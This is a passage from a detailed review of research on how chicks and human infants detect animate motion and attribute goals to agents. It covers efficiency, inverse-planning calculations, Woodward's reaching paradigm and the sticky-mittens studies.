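The babies watched two objects cross a screen, one at a constant speed and the other at a changing speed. The researchers tested 61 babies but excluded 13 who cried, grew tired or looked almost entirely to one side. The remaining 48 were in four groups of 11 to 13. Babies had no preference for an object that sped up once (47.8% of their looking time), slowed down once (49.4%), or slowed down and then sped up (49.3%). They preferred an object that sped up and then slowed down (55.1%), and 11 of the 13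 babies in that group looked at it longer.

This is weak evidence on its own. If newborns had no real preferences, the chance of at least one of four independent experiments passing the usual 5% threshold would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. The result is more believable because the successful pattern was the same one that attracted chicks. Vallortigara offers another explanation, that newborns may have learned the pattern from their own movements. A hand reaching for something speeds up and then slows as it arrives, and babies' hands seem to move like this even in the womb.

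In an earlier test of self-propulsion by Di Giorgio and others (2017), newborns preferred to watch an object that visibly started from rest over one already moving when it appeared. The comparison is less exact than Mascalzoni's because the babies saw no objects pushed into motion, and a sudden start is noticeable whatever caused it.

There is more evidence on biological motion. Simion, Regolin and Bulf (2008) followed up the chick experiments by showing two-day-old babies a walking hen represented by moving dots. Few newborns have seen a hen walk, so experience is unlikely to explain a preference for its motion. This study and later ones found that newborns look longer at biological motion than at dots that move randomly or turn like a solid object, and longer at an upright walker than at an upside-down one. According to *Three Months-Old' Preferences for Biological Motion Configuration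 and Its Subsequent Decline*, newborns, like chicks, show no preference between a normal walker and a scrambled one.

*Four-Day-Old Human Neonates Look Longer at Non-Biological Motions* (Méary, Kitromilides and colleagues, 2007) reports the opposite result. Babies watched single dots, some of which changed speed the way a person's moving hand does, and looked longer at the dots that did not. Méary and colleagues suggest that the unnatural movement violated the babies' expectations, and that newborns are therefore still sensitive to biological motion. That is possible, but longer looking at either display could then count as sensitivity, and looking times alone cannot show whether a baby is attracted to a movement or surprised by it. Chicks provide clearer evidence because they walk to what they prefer.

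The babies' preference also disappears and then returns. *A Longitudinal Investigation of Preferential Attention to Biological Motion* reports repeated tests of 116 infants between the ages of 2 and 24 months. The preference was absent in the second month, returned by the third, and then grew stronger with age.

### An inborn bias followed by learning

Morton and Johnson (1991) proposed a two-stage account of how infants come to recognise faces, and Vallortigara and colleagues applied a similar one to how chicks respond to movement. An inborn system first directs the young animal's attention to the right kind of things, such as those that move semi-rigidly or have something like a face. A separate learning system then picks up their details. In chicks this happens through imprinting, when they learn what a particular hen looks like and how she walks.

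The account explains why a chick's attraction to cats does it little harm. In a normal nest, the first semi-rigid thing a chick sees is almost certainly its mother, so a crude bias is enough to make it imprint on her. A more detailed bias might be harder to inherit and would bring little benefit. Species differ in how much of this recognition is learned. Konrad Lorenz, who made imprinting famous, observed in 1935 that newly hatched greylag geese would follow a human keeper but newly hatched curlews would not. He took this to mean that the curlew has an inborn outline of what its parent should look like.

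*I like the way you move* (Lunghi and Di Giorgio, 2024) applies the same idea to babies. It suggests that newborns turn towards living movement by reflex, and that slower, voluntary attention takes over at around two or three months. This could explain why the preference disappears in the second month and returns in the third, though other changes at that age could also be responsible. Infants do not begin to recognise the overall shape of a walker in the dots until about five months, which also suggests that the ability to recognise particular kinds of animal develops with experience.

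The account closely resembles Biro and Leslie's model, in which a few triggers start infants learning to recognise agents. Chicks provide good evidence for triggers, but not for the core notion of a goal-directed agent that the model also includes.

Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor almost 300 million years ago, and Vallortigara takes the similarity between chicks and babies to mean that the biases are ancient. If both inherited the biases from that ancestor, the biases evolved only once, which is little evidence that other predictors would use the same cues. It would be better evidence that the cues are useful to a wide variety of learners if the two lineages evolved the biases separately. The chick and newborn experiments don't show which happened.

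### Brain regions

Lemaire and Vallortigara summarise brain scans of human adults watching moving dots. Several areas respond to biological motion, especially part of the right superior temporal sulcus, a groove along the side of the brain. The amygdala also seems to be involved. In babies, that part of the sulcus begins to respond selectively to biological motion only at about seven or eight months.

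Newborns must therefore be using something else, and researchers have proposed the superior colliculus, a structure beneath the cortex that helps direct the eyes. Lunghi and Di Giorgio describe the neural basis of the newborn biases as "almost speculative". The scalp recordings complicate the proposal, since newborns' responses to face-like patterns involved roughly the areas of cortex that adults use for faces. Vallortigara also cites a 16-year-old boy who could not recognise faces after meningitis damaged his brain on his first day of life. His case suggests that other parts of the brain cannot fully take over face recognition, but not that the damaged part already contained a template for faces.

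The evidence from chicks is more direct. Lorenzi and colleagues (2017) found that animate movement activates the septal and preoptic areas in chicks with no visual experience. These areas, deep in the forebrain, are involved in social behaviour in many vertebrates. Matsushima and colleagues (2022) found that blocking certain signals of the neurotransmitter acetylcholine before hatching impaired the preference for biological motion, so the preference depends on how the brain develops in the egg.

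### Cues without goals

The experiments give good reason to think that evolution has prepared chicks, and probably babies, to attend to certain cues, but none of them shows that a chick represents a goal. A chick could approach the self-propelled oval because it is attracted to things that start moving on their own, without any idea of where the oval is heading. Mascalzoni treats self-propulsion as a cue to animacy, not to goals. Even in infants, several studies suggest that self-propelled motion is neither necessary nor sufficient for attributing a goal, as *Domain-specific perceptual causality in children depends on the spatio-temporal configuration* points out.

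An experimenter could test whether chicks attribute goals by moving the thing an object had been approaching and checking whether the chicks expect the object to head for the new place. The family scene came closest to giving chicks a goal to notice, since the small discs kept gathering round the large one wherever it went. The chicks did not reliably prefer this scene to a version with the same timing in which the small discs went in random directions. They may still have noticed the difference, because a preference test measures what attracts a chick and can easily miss what it understands.

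## The ball and the barrier: infants' expectation of efficient action

In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995) tested human infants for goal attribution, which the chick experiments did not test.

Each infant watched an animation in which a small ball approached a larger one by jumping over an obstacle between them. The animation repeated until the infant's looks grew short. The experimenters then removed the obstacle and showed two test events. In one, the small ball made the same jump as before. In the other, it went straight to the large ball. The infants looked longer at the jump. If they had simply been attracted to something new, they should have looked longer at the straight path, which they had not seen before.

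A control group addressed the possibility that infants just enjoy watching jumps. These infants first saw the small ball make the same jump, but with the obstacle behind it, where it blocked nothing. They then saw the same test events as the other infants and did not show the same preference for the jump. The two groups differed only in whether the ball had needed to jump in the events they saw first.

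In *Goal attribution without agency cues*, Csibra, Gergely and colleagues (1999) repeated the test with younger infants. Nine-month-olds responded as the 12-month-olds had, but six-month-olds did not. Csibra (2003) reports in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* that the difference in looking time between the jump and the straight path was significant at the 5% level for both nine- and 12-month-olds.

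In another of the 1999 experiments, the researchers removed the signs that the ball moved by itself or was alive, leaving only the information an infant would need to judge whether its route was efficient. Infants still seemed to attribute a goal to the ball, whereas the chicks had responded to cues without showing any grasp of a goal.

### The teleological stance

The "intentional stance" in the 1995 title is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Two of the researchers, Csibra and Gergely (1998), argued in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* that infants need not attribute beliefs and desires. They proposed that infants take a "teleological stance", explaining an action by the end it serves. An infant connects what the ball does, the state it ends up in, and physical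 constraints such as the obstacle. These fit together only if, given the constraints, the action is the most efficient way to reach the end state. This requirement is the efficiency principle, which they called the principle of rational action.

They illustrate the difference with the joke about why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" explains the crossing by its result, while "It wanted to be on the other side" explains it by the chicken's earlier state of mind. An observer who knows only where the chicken is going can predict that it will walk round a parked car. Similarly, an infant who knows where the obstacle is can work out the ball's route without thinking that the ball knows or wants anything.

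If infants connect the action, the goal and the constraints in this way, they should be able to work out any one of them from the other two. In the original experiment, they worked out the action. Csibra describes two other animations used to test whether 12-month-olds could also work out the goal and the constraints.

In one study, a large ball chased a small ball, which escaped through a gap too narrow for the large one. The large ball went round the barriers and followed it off the screen, so the infants never saw how the chase ended. When the experimenters widened the gap, infants looked longer if the large ball still took the detour than if it went through. Another group saw the small ball stop after both balls had left the original scene. These infants looked longer if the large ball went past it than if it stopped beside it. Both results suggest that the infants had worked out that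 the large ball was trying to catch the small one.

In the other animation, a screen hid the space a ball jumped over. When the screen came away, infants looked longer if the space was empty than if it contained an obstacle. No law of physics requires an obstacle there, so an infant would expect one only if it assumed that the ball had a reason to jump.

Infants also seem to take efficiency into account when they imitate people. In Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002), 14-month-olds watched an adult switch on a light by touching it with her forehead. Most infants copied this when her hands were free, but only a minority did when she was holding a blanket round her shoulders. Those who saw her with the blanket may have understood that she used her head because her hands were occupied, and that their own hands were free. But the blanket may have distracted them instead, so this evidence is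 weaker than it first appears.

The teleological stance fails when somebody acts on a false belief. A man who searches an empty drawer for his keys is not taking an efficient route to them, given where they really are. Csibra and Gergely suggest that children deal with such cases by extending the system they already have. Goals become desires in the agent's mind, constraints become beliefs, and the assumption of efficiency stays the same. They compare this to introducing imaginary numbers so that every real number has a square root. People can still ignore an agent's beliefs when they are true, just as they can still use real numbers when those are enough.

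This is a hypothesis about development, and Csibra and Gergely accept that their experiments do not rule out that infants attribute desires from the start. They predicted that autistic children, who often have difficulty with tests of belief, would have no difficulty attributing goals. Csibra later cited two studies in which autistic people attributed goals to animated shapes much as typical children do. Other researchers have found that autistic people describe the Heider and Simmel film differently, so the evidence is mixed.

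### Inverse planning

Real agents dawdle, wander and make mistakes, so a principle that allows only the most efficient route is too strict. Psychologists' computer models of how people understand actions use a graded version, which Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) called inverse planning. The observer considers how an agent with a given goal would plan its route, then reasons backwards from the route the agent took to the goal it probably had.

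The planning step uses the rule

P(path | goal) ∝ exp(−β × cost of path),

where the symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Costly paths are unlikely, and β sets how unlikely they are. If β is zero, the agent ignores cost and takes every path equally often. If β is very large, it almost always takes the cheapest. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, state the rule in terms of expected utility, which in simple cases is the reward for reaching the goal minus the cost of getting there. When all the paths lead to the same goal, the reward cancels out and only the cost matters.

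Suppose that the straight path to the large ball costs 10 units of effort, the jump costs 14, and β is 0.5. With the barrier in place, the small ball can reach its goal only by jumping, so the jump has a probability of 1. Once the barrier has gone, the probability of a jump is

P(jump) = e^(−7) / (e^(−5) + e^(−7)) = 1 / (1 + e²) ≈ 0.12.

The straight path has the remaining probability, about 0.88. Surprise is usually measured as −log₂ P, in bits. The jump has zero surprise when the barrier is present and about 3 bits when it is absent, roughly the surprise of getting three heads in three coin tosses. Without the barrier, the straight path has only about 0.2 bits.

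These costs are invented, and the result also depends on β. At β = 2, for example, the needless jump would have a surprisal of about 11.5 bits. But for any β above zero, the jump is more surprising than the straight path once the barrier is gone, which fits the finding that infants look longer at the jump. The rule does not predict how many seconds they will look.

To reason backwards, the observer uses Bayes' rule:

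P(goal | path) ∝ P(path | goal) × P(goal).

This helps explain the control group. Suppose an infant at first thinks it equally likely that the small ball is heading for the large one and that it just jumps about half the time, whatever is in the way. If the barrier blocks the path, each jump is twice as likely under the first idea, and after six jumps the odds are 64 to 1 in its favour. If the barrier is behind the ball, each jump has a probability of 0.12 under the first idea and 0.5 under the second. After six jumps, the odds are about 5,400 to 1 in favour of the second idea, so the infant no longer has a reason to expect a straight path.

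Adults' judgements fit calculations of this kind quite well. In one task that Ying and colleagues used, people saw the route an astronaut took across alien terrain to pick up packages, then judged how hard each type of ground was to cross and how much the astronaut valued each package. Ying and colleagues built a system that uses an AI model to translate the pictures and instructions into a formal description, then does the inverse planning explicitly. Its answers matched people's more closely than those of larger AI models that answered directly, including OpenAI's o3, though more recent models may do better. Researchers had already modelled some of the tasks successfully by hand with inverse planning, so the tasks suited the method. A close match with adults also does not show that infants do the same calculation.

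### Six-month-olds and new obstacles

An infant could pass the original test without any notion of efficiency. It might know that things go straight when nothing is in the way, or have learned during the experiment that this ball jumps only when something is underneath it. In *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions*, Liu and Spelke (2017) report three experiments, each with 20 infants, designed to exclude such explanations.

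The agent was a red ball with eyes and a smile. It set off towards a blue cone, but a barrier fell in front of it, and it backed away and leapt over. The barriers were 6, 5 or 3 units high, and the ball rose to 9.5, 8.5 or 6.5 units to clear them. In the test, the barrier was only 1 unit high, and the ball made either an unfamiliar low jump of 4.5 units or a familiar high leap of 9.5 units. The infants looked at the high leap for an average of 16.2 seconds and the low jump for 11.4. Both paths were curved, so a rule that agents travel in straight lines cannot explain the difference.

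All the jumps took the same time, so the high leap was also faster, and perhaps infants like fast movement. In the second experiment, the barrier fell beyond the cone, which made every jump unnecessary. Infants now looked at the high leap for 11.2 seconds and the low jump for 12.8, which is not a reliable difference. However, the contrast between the two experiments only just passed the 5% threshold (p = 0.042), and it no longer did when Liu and Spelke left out one infant with an unusually large effect on the result (p = 0.081).

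Another possibility is that infants in the first experiment had simply noticed that the ball always rose exactly 3.5 units above the barrier. Infants in the third experiment therefore began with the unnecessary jumps from the second, then saw the low barrier fall in the ball's path for the first time. They looked longer at the high leap (12.5 seconds versus 10.2), so they seemed to expect an efficient jump from a ball that had never made one. In principle, they could still have noticed that higher barriers went with higher jumps, even when the barriers were beyond the cone. But infants in the second experiment could have noticed this too, and they showed no sign of having done so.

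Liu and Spelke conclude that infants hold an "overhypothesis", a general assumption that guides what they learn about particular cases. On this view, infants assume that agents keep their effort low, even after seeing a particular agent waste it. This result seems to conflict with the simple calculation above, in which repeated unnecessary jumps make it very unlikely that the ball has a goal. The two are compatible if infants treat a new obstacle as a new situation and reconsider whether the ball has a goal.

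These infants succeeded, though infants of the same age had failed in the 1999 study. The ball's eyes and smile may have helped, or the thud of the barrier may have drawn attention to the obstacle. Csibra also reported in 2008 that infants of six and a half months attributed goals to inanimate agents, so the earlier failure probably had as much to do with the display as with the infants' age.

### Inferring how much an agent values a goal

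If infants understand that agents avoid effort, they might work out that an agent who makes a great effort to get something must want it badly. Liu, Ullman and colleagues tested this with 80 infants in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (2017).

In their first experiment, an animated agent approached two other characters, a square and a triangle. When the square called, the agent jumped over a low barrier to reach it but turned back from a medium one. When the triangle called, the agent jumped the medium barrier and turned back from a high one. The refusals matter because they put an upper limit on each character's value. Suppose the barriers cost 1, 2 and 3 units of effort. The agent's utility is

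U = R − C,

the reward minus the cost, and the agent acts only if this is positive. The square must then be worth between 1 and 2 units, and the triangle between 2 and 3.

In the test, the agent stood between the two characters on flat ground, so both were equally easy to reach. If infants had worked out that the agent valued the triangle more, they should have looked longer when the agent went to the square. They did, in this experiment and in two others in which the agent climbed ramps or leapt across gaps.

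| Effort required | Infants | Agent chooses the lower-value character | Agent chooses the higher-value character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumping barriers | 24 | 28.4 s | 21.8 s |
| Climbing ramps | 24 | 30.9 s | 27.1 s |
| Leaping gaps | 32 | 23.1 s | 17.5 s |

The agent had approached and refused each character equally often, and it made the same pleased sound before each successful approach. Infants therefore could not have identified its favourite from how often it visited each character or how pleased it sounded. The experimenters used ramps to rule out explanations based on the distance or speed of travel, and gaps to rule out the idea that agents simply climb higher for things they like.

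The differences were moderate, at 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. The last two experiments used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction, but the results would also have passed the 5% threshold with the stricter two-sided test. It is less certain what kind of cost the infants had in mind. Before the gap experiment, they watched a ball roll over an edge and shatter, so they may have seen the wider gaps as more dangerous rather than more tiring. Risk is also a cost, but Liu and colleagues leave open whether infants weigh it against rewards as they do physical effort.

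Liu and colleagues also compared computer models of the infants' reasoning. Some used only costs or only rewards, and others relied on visible features such as the length of a path. Only the model that combined abstract costs and rewards accounted for these results and a range of earlier ones. This is good evidence that infants can use cost and reward together, but weaker evidence that they do the model's calculations. An infant who assumed that agents prefer whatever they work hardest to get would also expect the agent to choose the triangle.

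### Where the expectation comes from

None of these experiments shows that the expectation of efficiency is inborn, since even a six-month-old has had time to learn that people rarely waste effort. Liu and Spelke ruled out learning during the experiment, but their infants may have learned the rule beforehand.

Researchers disagree about what kind of experience infants would need. One possibility is that infants understand goals by relating other people's actions to their own. Ten-month-olds cannot jump over barriers, so they could not be relating a jump to their own jumping, but they have lifted their arms and balanced against gravity. Another possibility is that infants are born with the efficiency principle and have to learn only how much effort different actions take. A compromise is that they begin with rough assumptions about agents and fill them in as they learn about the physical world.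 Liu (2021) argues that three-month-olds are unsure whether reaching is an intentional action until they have some experience of it.

Researchers also disagree about whether the principle or the cues come first. Biro and Leslie's model of triggers would suggest that the cues do. Biro, Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *The role of behavioral cues in understanding goal-directed actions in infancy*, argue that infants can at first attribute a goal to anything that acts efficiently, and only later learn that such things usually move by themselves. By 12 months, infants attribute goals more readily to objects that seem to move by themselves than to objects launched by something else. They may have learned the connection, but they could also have an inborn sensitivity to self-movement that isn't essential for attributing goals.

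### Why efficiency might suit any predictor

If a chair might or might not be in the way at each of ten places in a kitchen, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible layouts. An observer who predicted a cat's movements from memory could need a separate route for every combination of layout, starting point and destination. An observer who knows that the cat is going to its bowl and that cats avoid unnecessary effort can work out the route from the positions of the chairs, even in a layout the observer has never seen. The same principle applies to a dog or a toddler, although the observer must know what each can do, for example that the cat can jump onto the table but the toddler can't.

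Any predictor can make this saving, whatever its evolutionary history. The principle is also roughly true of animals, since wasted effort uses up energy and time. A predictor might therefore learn the principle from enough examples, without any built-in help, and researchers have run similar tests on neural networks to see whether they do. However, working out a route takes more computation than remembering one, so a predictor that only ever sees a few layouts may do better to memorise them.

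Efficiency also does not identify agents unless the observer limits what can count as a goal. A person who dances across a room takes an inefficient route to the far wall, but moves efficiently if the goal is to dance. If any movement can be its own goal, every movement is efficient and the principle predicts nothing. The teleological stance that Csibra describes avoids this by taking the goal to be the state in which the action ends. This definition works for a ball that jumps a barrier, but it leaves out much of what people do for its own sake.

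## The reaching hand and the moving box: what infants credit with goals

The ball in the barrier experiments had only one thing to approach, so infants did not have to work out which thing was its goal. Most actions are more ambiguous. A woman who reaches towards the left side of a table may want the teddy bear there, or she may be about to wipe that spot. Woodward (1998) devised a test of whether infants assume the goal is the object or the place, and psychologists have used versions of it ever since.

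Woodward showed each infant an actor repeatedly reaching for and grasping one of two toys, side by side on a curtained stage, until the infant looked only briefly. Woodward then swapped the toys. In one test event, the actor grasped the same toy as before, so her arm followed a new path. In the other, her arm followed the old path and she grasped the other toy. An infant who had registered only the movement should look longer at the new path, while an infant who had registered what the actor was reaching for should look longer at the new toy. Six- and nine-month-olds looked longer at the new toy, and five-month-olds showed a similar but weaker pattern.

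Anything that touches a toy draws attention to it, so infants might have noticed the change of toy for that reason alone. Woodward therefore showed other nine-month-olds a rod, about the size of the actor's arm, touching the toy. These infants did not show the pattern, and neither did six-month-olds who watched a mechanical claw close on the toy. Woodward (1999) found that five- and nine-month-olds also attributed no such goal to a person who touched a toy with the back of her hand. *Is Agency Skin Deep?*, by Guajardo and Woodward, found that covering the hand with a glove removed the effect at seven and 12 months. But Hofer, Hauf and Aschersleben (2005) found that nine-month-olds treated a claw as goal-directed if they could see a person holding it. Infants may also credit a claw with agency when it does harm.

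These infants had watched hands pick things up every day, so they might know a lot about hands without having a general idea of an agent. Their reactions to unfamiliar things are better evidence of whether they have that idea.

### Unfamiliar things that infants treat as agents

Luo and Baillargeon (2005), in *Can a Self-Propelled Box Have a Goal?*, tested two opposing views. If infants learn about goals from their experience of people and only gradually extend the idea to other things, young infants should attribute goals only to people. If infants have a specialised system that responds to features such as self-propulsion, they should also attribute goals to objects with those features. Five-month-olds, then the youngest infants known to attribute goals to people, also attributed them to a box that moved by itself. Luo (2011) later reported that three-month-olds attribute goals to a non-human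 agent.

However, studies suggest that self-propulsion alone is not enough for infants to credit a thing with a goal. This is evidence against the psychologist David Premack's proposal that people automatically see self-started motion as intentional. According to *Domain-specific perceptual causality in children depends on the spatio-temporal configuration*, these studies attracted little notice because most of the data came from control conditions. Infants seem to need some sign that a thing's movements depend on its surroundings, as the ball's jumps depended on the barrier.

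Infants do use self-propulsion to judge how an object may behave physically. In Luo, Kaufman and Baillargeon (2009), *Young Infants' Reasoning About Physical Events Involving Inert and Self-Propelled Objects*, infants of five to six and a half months saw a box that either moved by itself or moved only when a hand pushed it. They were surprised when the inert box reversed direction unaided, stayed still when something hit it, or hung in mid-air, but not when the self-propelled box did. In *Young infants' expectations about self-propelled objects*, Baillargeon, Wu and colleagues propose that infants credit such a box with an internal source of energy, much like Leslie's FORCE, which an object can have without having a goal.

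Infants also notice whether a thing responds to them. Johnson, Slaughter and Carey (1998) showed 12-month-olds an unfamiliar object that turned to one side. The infants looked where it had turned if it had a face, or if it had no face but had beeped and flashed a light in response to their sounds and waves. They did not follow its turn if it had no face and had not responded to them. In a similar experiment by Deligianni and others (2011), eight-month-olds followed the attention of an animated shape that had moved in response to their gaze.

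Mirrors and pianos respond to people too, so responsiveness is a fallible cue. The psychologist John Watson suggested that from about four months infants prefer responses that are frequent but not perfectly reliable, which would direct them towards people. Lemaire and colleagues similarly suggested that discs that always react after the same delay may look mechanical to chicks.

Beier and Carey (2013), in *Contingency Is Not Enough*, asked whether infants would treat an object as an agent after watching it respond to somebody else. They used a furry, faceless brown object, roughly box-shaped, with a cushion at one end. In their first experiment, 75 infants of 12 and 13 months each saw one of three scenes. A man chatted to the object and it replied in beeps, or he clapped at it playfully and it beeped back, or he looked at the floor in silence while it beeped in the same pattern. The object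 then turned towards one of two lamps. Further experiments kept the timing of the responses the same and varied what the man did. Only some of these exchanges led infants to follow the object's turns, or adults to describe it in psychological words. Beier and Carey concluded that an onlooker must be able to see the exchange as social. When the object responds to the infant directly, the timing may be enough.

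Johnson and her colleagues found in several studies that after infants watch an object hold a conversation in beeps, they treat its movement across a stage as directed at a goal. Beeping at the right moments has no obvious connection with heading for a particular place, so an infant who moves from one to the other seems to be using an idea that covers both. A concept of an agent would provide such an idea, while a collection of separate reflexes would not. But these infants were about a year old and could have learned the connection from the people around them, who both hold conversations and pursue goals.

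### What infants expect to find inside

*Can a Self-Propelled Box Have a Goal?* shows that infants can attribute goals to a self-propelled object. In Setoh, Wu and colleagues (2013), *Young Infants Have Biological Expectations About Animals*, eight-month-olds also distinguished self-propulsion from agency. The infants saw unfamiliar objects and then discovered that they were hollow. They reacted as if something were wrong only when the object had both moved by itself and behaved like an agent, in this case by interacting with an experimenter. If infants regarded everything self-propelled as an agent, self-propulsion alone should have caused this reaction.

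Fur could take the place of agentive behaviour. One of the objects, according to National Geographic, was a can covered in brown beaver fur. Infants looked longer at the hollow can if it had moved by itself than if it had stayed still. They did not seem bothered by a hollow box covered in tan paper, whether or not it had moved. They also noticed something wrong when a furry, self-propelled object rattled as though mostly empty.

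Kominsky, Li and Carey (2022) summarize the pattern slightly differently in *Infants' Attributions of Insides and Animacy in Causal Interactions*. They say infants expect an object to have insides when it has at least two of three signs of being an animal: fur, self-propelled motion, and responsive interaction with a person. Infants might then be adding up evidence for a single category, "animal", rather than combining two distinct concepts. They must still register each sign separately to do this, but that is a weaker claim than saying they have separate concepts of self-propulsion and agency.

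Kominsky and colleagues also tested what infants think about objects that something else sets moving. Ten-month-olds looked longer at a hollow puppet that had moved by itself than at one that had made the same movements in a person's hand. However, when one puppet ran into another and set it moving, infants looked equally long at the two when both turned out to be hollow. In a third experiment, infants looked longer at a hollow furry object that a plain box had struck than at the hollow box, so they apparently had not attributed the struck object's motion to the collision.

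Chicks in Mascalzoni's experiments seemed to draw this distinction within days of hatching. But Kominsky and colleagues report that Wood and Wood (2019) failed to replicate that result, so it is less secure than the findings that chicks respond to biological motion and changes of speed.

Baillargeon told the University of Illinois that babies "seem to be born equipped with abstract expectations" about physical objects and minds. The insides experiments tested whether infants also have expectations about animals as living things, but they cannot by themselves show that such expectations are inborn. Infants seldom see inside an animal, so they probably don't learn these expectations by direct observation. But by eight months they have handled many solid and hollow things and been held by many people, and they might have learned from that.

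### Do infants learn about goals by having them?

Three-month-olds usually fail Woodward's test, looking equally long whether the actor takes a new toy or follows a new path. Infants begin to reach for and pick up objects at about four or five months, and the timing suggests that they learn about other people's goals through their own. On this view, an infant who has tried to grasp a ball can recognise the same attempt in someone else.

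Sommerville, Woodward and Needham (2005) tested the idea by giving three-month-olds the experience early. The infants wore Velcro-covered "sticky mittens", which let them pick up soft toys by batting at them. After a few minutes of practice, they looked longer in Woodward's test when the actor reached for a different toy, while untrained infants did not. Skerry, Carey and Spelke (2013) found that the training had a similar effect in a test of the efficiency principle. After seeing a person reach over a barrier, trained infants looked longer if she took the same roundabout path once the barrier was gone.

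Practice still matters later in the first year. *Infant action understanding* (Chung, Filippi and Woodward, 2024) reports a study of 80 infants in which nine-month-olds understood other people's actions better after being trained to use a tool. The benefit was greatest for infants who had been less able to use one action as a means to another.

The rival view is that the expectation belongs to core knowledge. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* defines core knowledge as a set of concepts that emerge early and form distinct systems for different domains, such as physics, psychology and number. If infants have a core system for agents, even those who can't yet do much themselves should expect people to pursue goals efficiently.

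Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019), in *Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants*, raise two difficulties for the mittens evidence. First, trained infants attribute a goal to another person only if she wears the same mittens and reaches for the same toys, but an infant who had discovered what a goal is should be able to apply the idea to a bare hand. Second, infants who had reached only for unobstructed toys were prepared for obstacles in the barrier test. A few minutes of batting at toys could hardly have taught them about obstacles, so they probably knew something about action beforehand.

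Liu and colleagues suggest that the mittens help by making a cause visible. When a person lifts a ball, an infant cannot see the ball's weight or the force of the grip. With Velcro, the toy moves as soon as the mitten touches it. If this is what helps, watching an action with an obvious effect should help infants just as much.

They tested this on 152 three-month-olds who had no training. A person reached over a barrier for a ball, adjusting her reach to the barrier's height. The barrier then disappeared, and she reached either directly or by the same detour, which was no longer needed. In some versions she picked the ball up, and in others it lit up and made a sound.

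| What the infants saw | Infants | Needless detour | Direct reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloved hand picks up the ball | 20 | 18.0 s | 16.8 s |
| Bare hand picks up the ball | 20 | 9.7 s | 8.0 s |
| Ball lights up at a touch | 20 | 15.4 s | 12.4 s |
| Ball lights up at a touch, but the barrier had been behind it | 20 | 8.8 s | 10.1 s |
| Ball lights up half a second after the hand stops 2 cm short | 20 | 15.3 s | 16.4 s |
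| Repeat: ball lights up at a touch | 26 | 12.2 s | 7.8 s |
| Repeat: ball lights up after the gap and delay | 26 | 11.4 s | 12.9 s |

Infants reliably looked longer at the detour if the ball lit up when touched, but not if a gap and a delay separated the hand from the effect. The control with the barrier behind the ball shows that the infants did not simply prefer curved movements. The results for lifting were weaker. Only the difference for the bare hand was significant at the 5% level, and it did not differ reliably from the difference for the gloved hand.

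These infants could not yet reach, so they had not learned to expect efficiency from their own reaching. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the infants might have learned it from three months of watching their parents. They also accept that their experiments do not rule out an explanation suggested by an anonymous reviewer, that the infants were responding to the disappearance of an obstacle on a familiar path and had no expectation that people act efficiently.

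### Learning a goal from a few reaches

The barrier experiments concern efficiency and don't explain why three-month-olds fail Woodward's test. Woo, Liu and Spelke (2023) offer an explanation in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*. In the original procedure, the actor always reaches for the same toy in the same place, so her goal could be either the toy or the place. Older infants assume that people reach for objects, but three-month-olds may not yet favor either interpretation.

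The argument can be put as a calculation. The odds that the actor wants the toy, after an infant has seen her reach, are

odds(toy : place | reaches) = odds(toy : place) × P(reaches | toy) / P(reaches | place).

When the toy never moves, both goals predict the same reaches, so watching them leaves the infant's odds unchanged. A nine-month-old who starts at nine to one in favour of the toy should be surprised when the actor takes a different one. A three-month-old who starts at even odds should look equally long at a reach for a new toy and a reach to a new place, as three-month-olds do. Now suppose the toy moves between two places and the actor follows it. If people act on their goal nine times in ten, each reach that fits the toy but not the place multiplies the odds in favour of the toy by 0.9/0.1, or 9. Three such reaches multiply them by 729. These figures are invented, but they show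 why a few varied reaches are more informative than many identical ones.

Woo and colleagues first repeated the ambiguous procedure with 20 infants, using objects that changed colour when touched. The infants looked equally long at both test events (22.0 seconds). In the next experiment, 24 infants saw an actor reach for the same object in two places. They then looked longer when the actor reached for a different object (13.2 seconds) than when the actor reached for the original object in a new place (9.5 seconds). When the actor had reached to one place for two different objects, infants looked longer at a reach to a new place (13.2 seconds) than at a reach for a new object in the old place (7.3 seconds). In a further experiment, infants showed the same preference after the actor had changed position, so that both test reaches followed unfamiliar paths.

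The infants might have learned only which object or place went with the change of colour. To test this, the last experiment had the actor look away and let the back of his hand fall on the object. The colour still changed, but infants looked about equally long at the two test events (11.4 and 11.6 seconds). Woo and colleagues conclude that infants have an abstract idea of a goal before they know which goals usually go with which actions. The control is good evidence that the manner of the movement matters, but it doesn't show why, because the passive movement differed from a reach in the direction of gaze, the control of the arm and the part of the hand that made contact.

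These are small groups of babies, and how well such findings replicate is a separate question. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, combined 76 studies of 1,899 infants and found that conceptual surprise affects how long infants look, even after accounting for visual novelty. Liu and Almeida (2022), in *Knowing before doing*, reanalysed the individual responses of 650 infants too young to reach, from eight papers. After accounting for age, the infants' understanding of goals and obstacles depended most on whether an action had a visible effect on contact and whether it gave unambiguous evidence of its goal.

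Acting is therefore probably one useful source of evidence about goals, but not the only one. *Exploring infant action processing*, a more recent paper, likewise suggests that sticky mittens may help because of the information infants obtain, not because of the movement itself. Woo and colleagues also raise an objection in principle, taken from earlier work by Saxe, Carey and Kanwisher, to the view that infants begin with their own goals. If an infant's experience of reaching consists only of light, sound and movement, it must already have some idea of a goal to find one there.

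### Social agents and language

Core knowledge need not include everything adults mean by "agent". Spelke has proposed that the first concept infants acquire beyond their core knowledge is that of a "social agent", who acts on objects to fulfil social goals, and that they acquire it only as they begin to learn their native language. Passing somebody a cup is an example of such an action, since the cup's movement makes sense only in terms of the other person.

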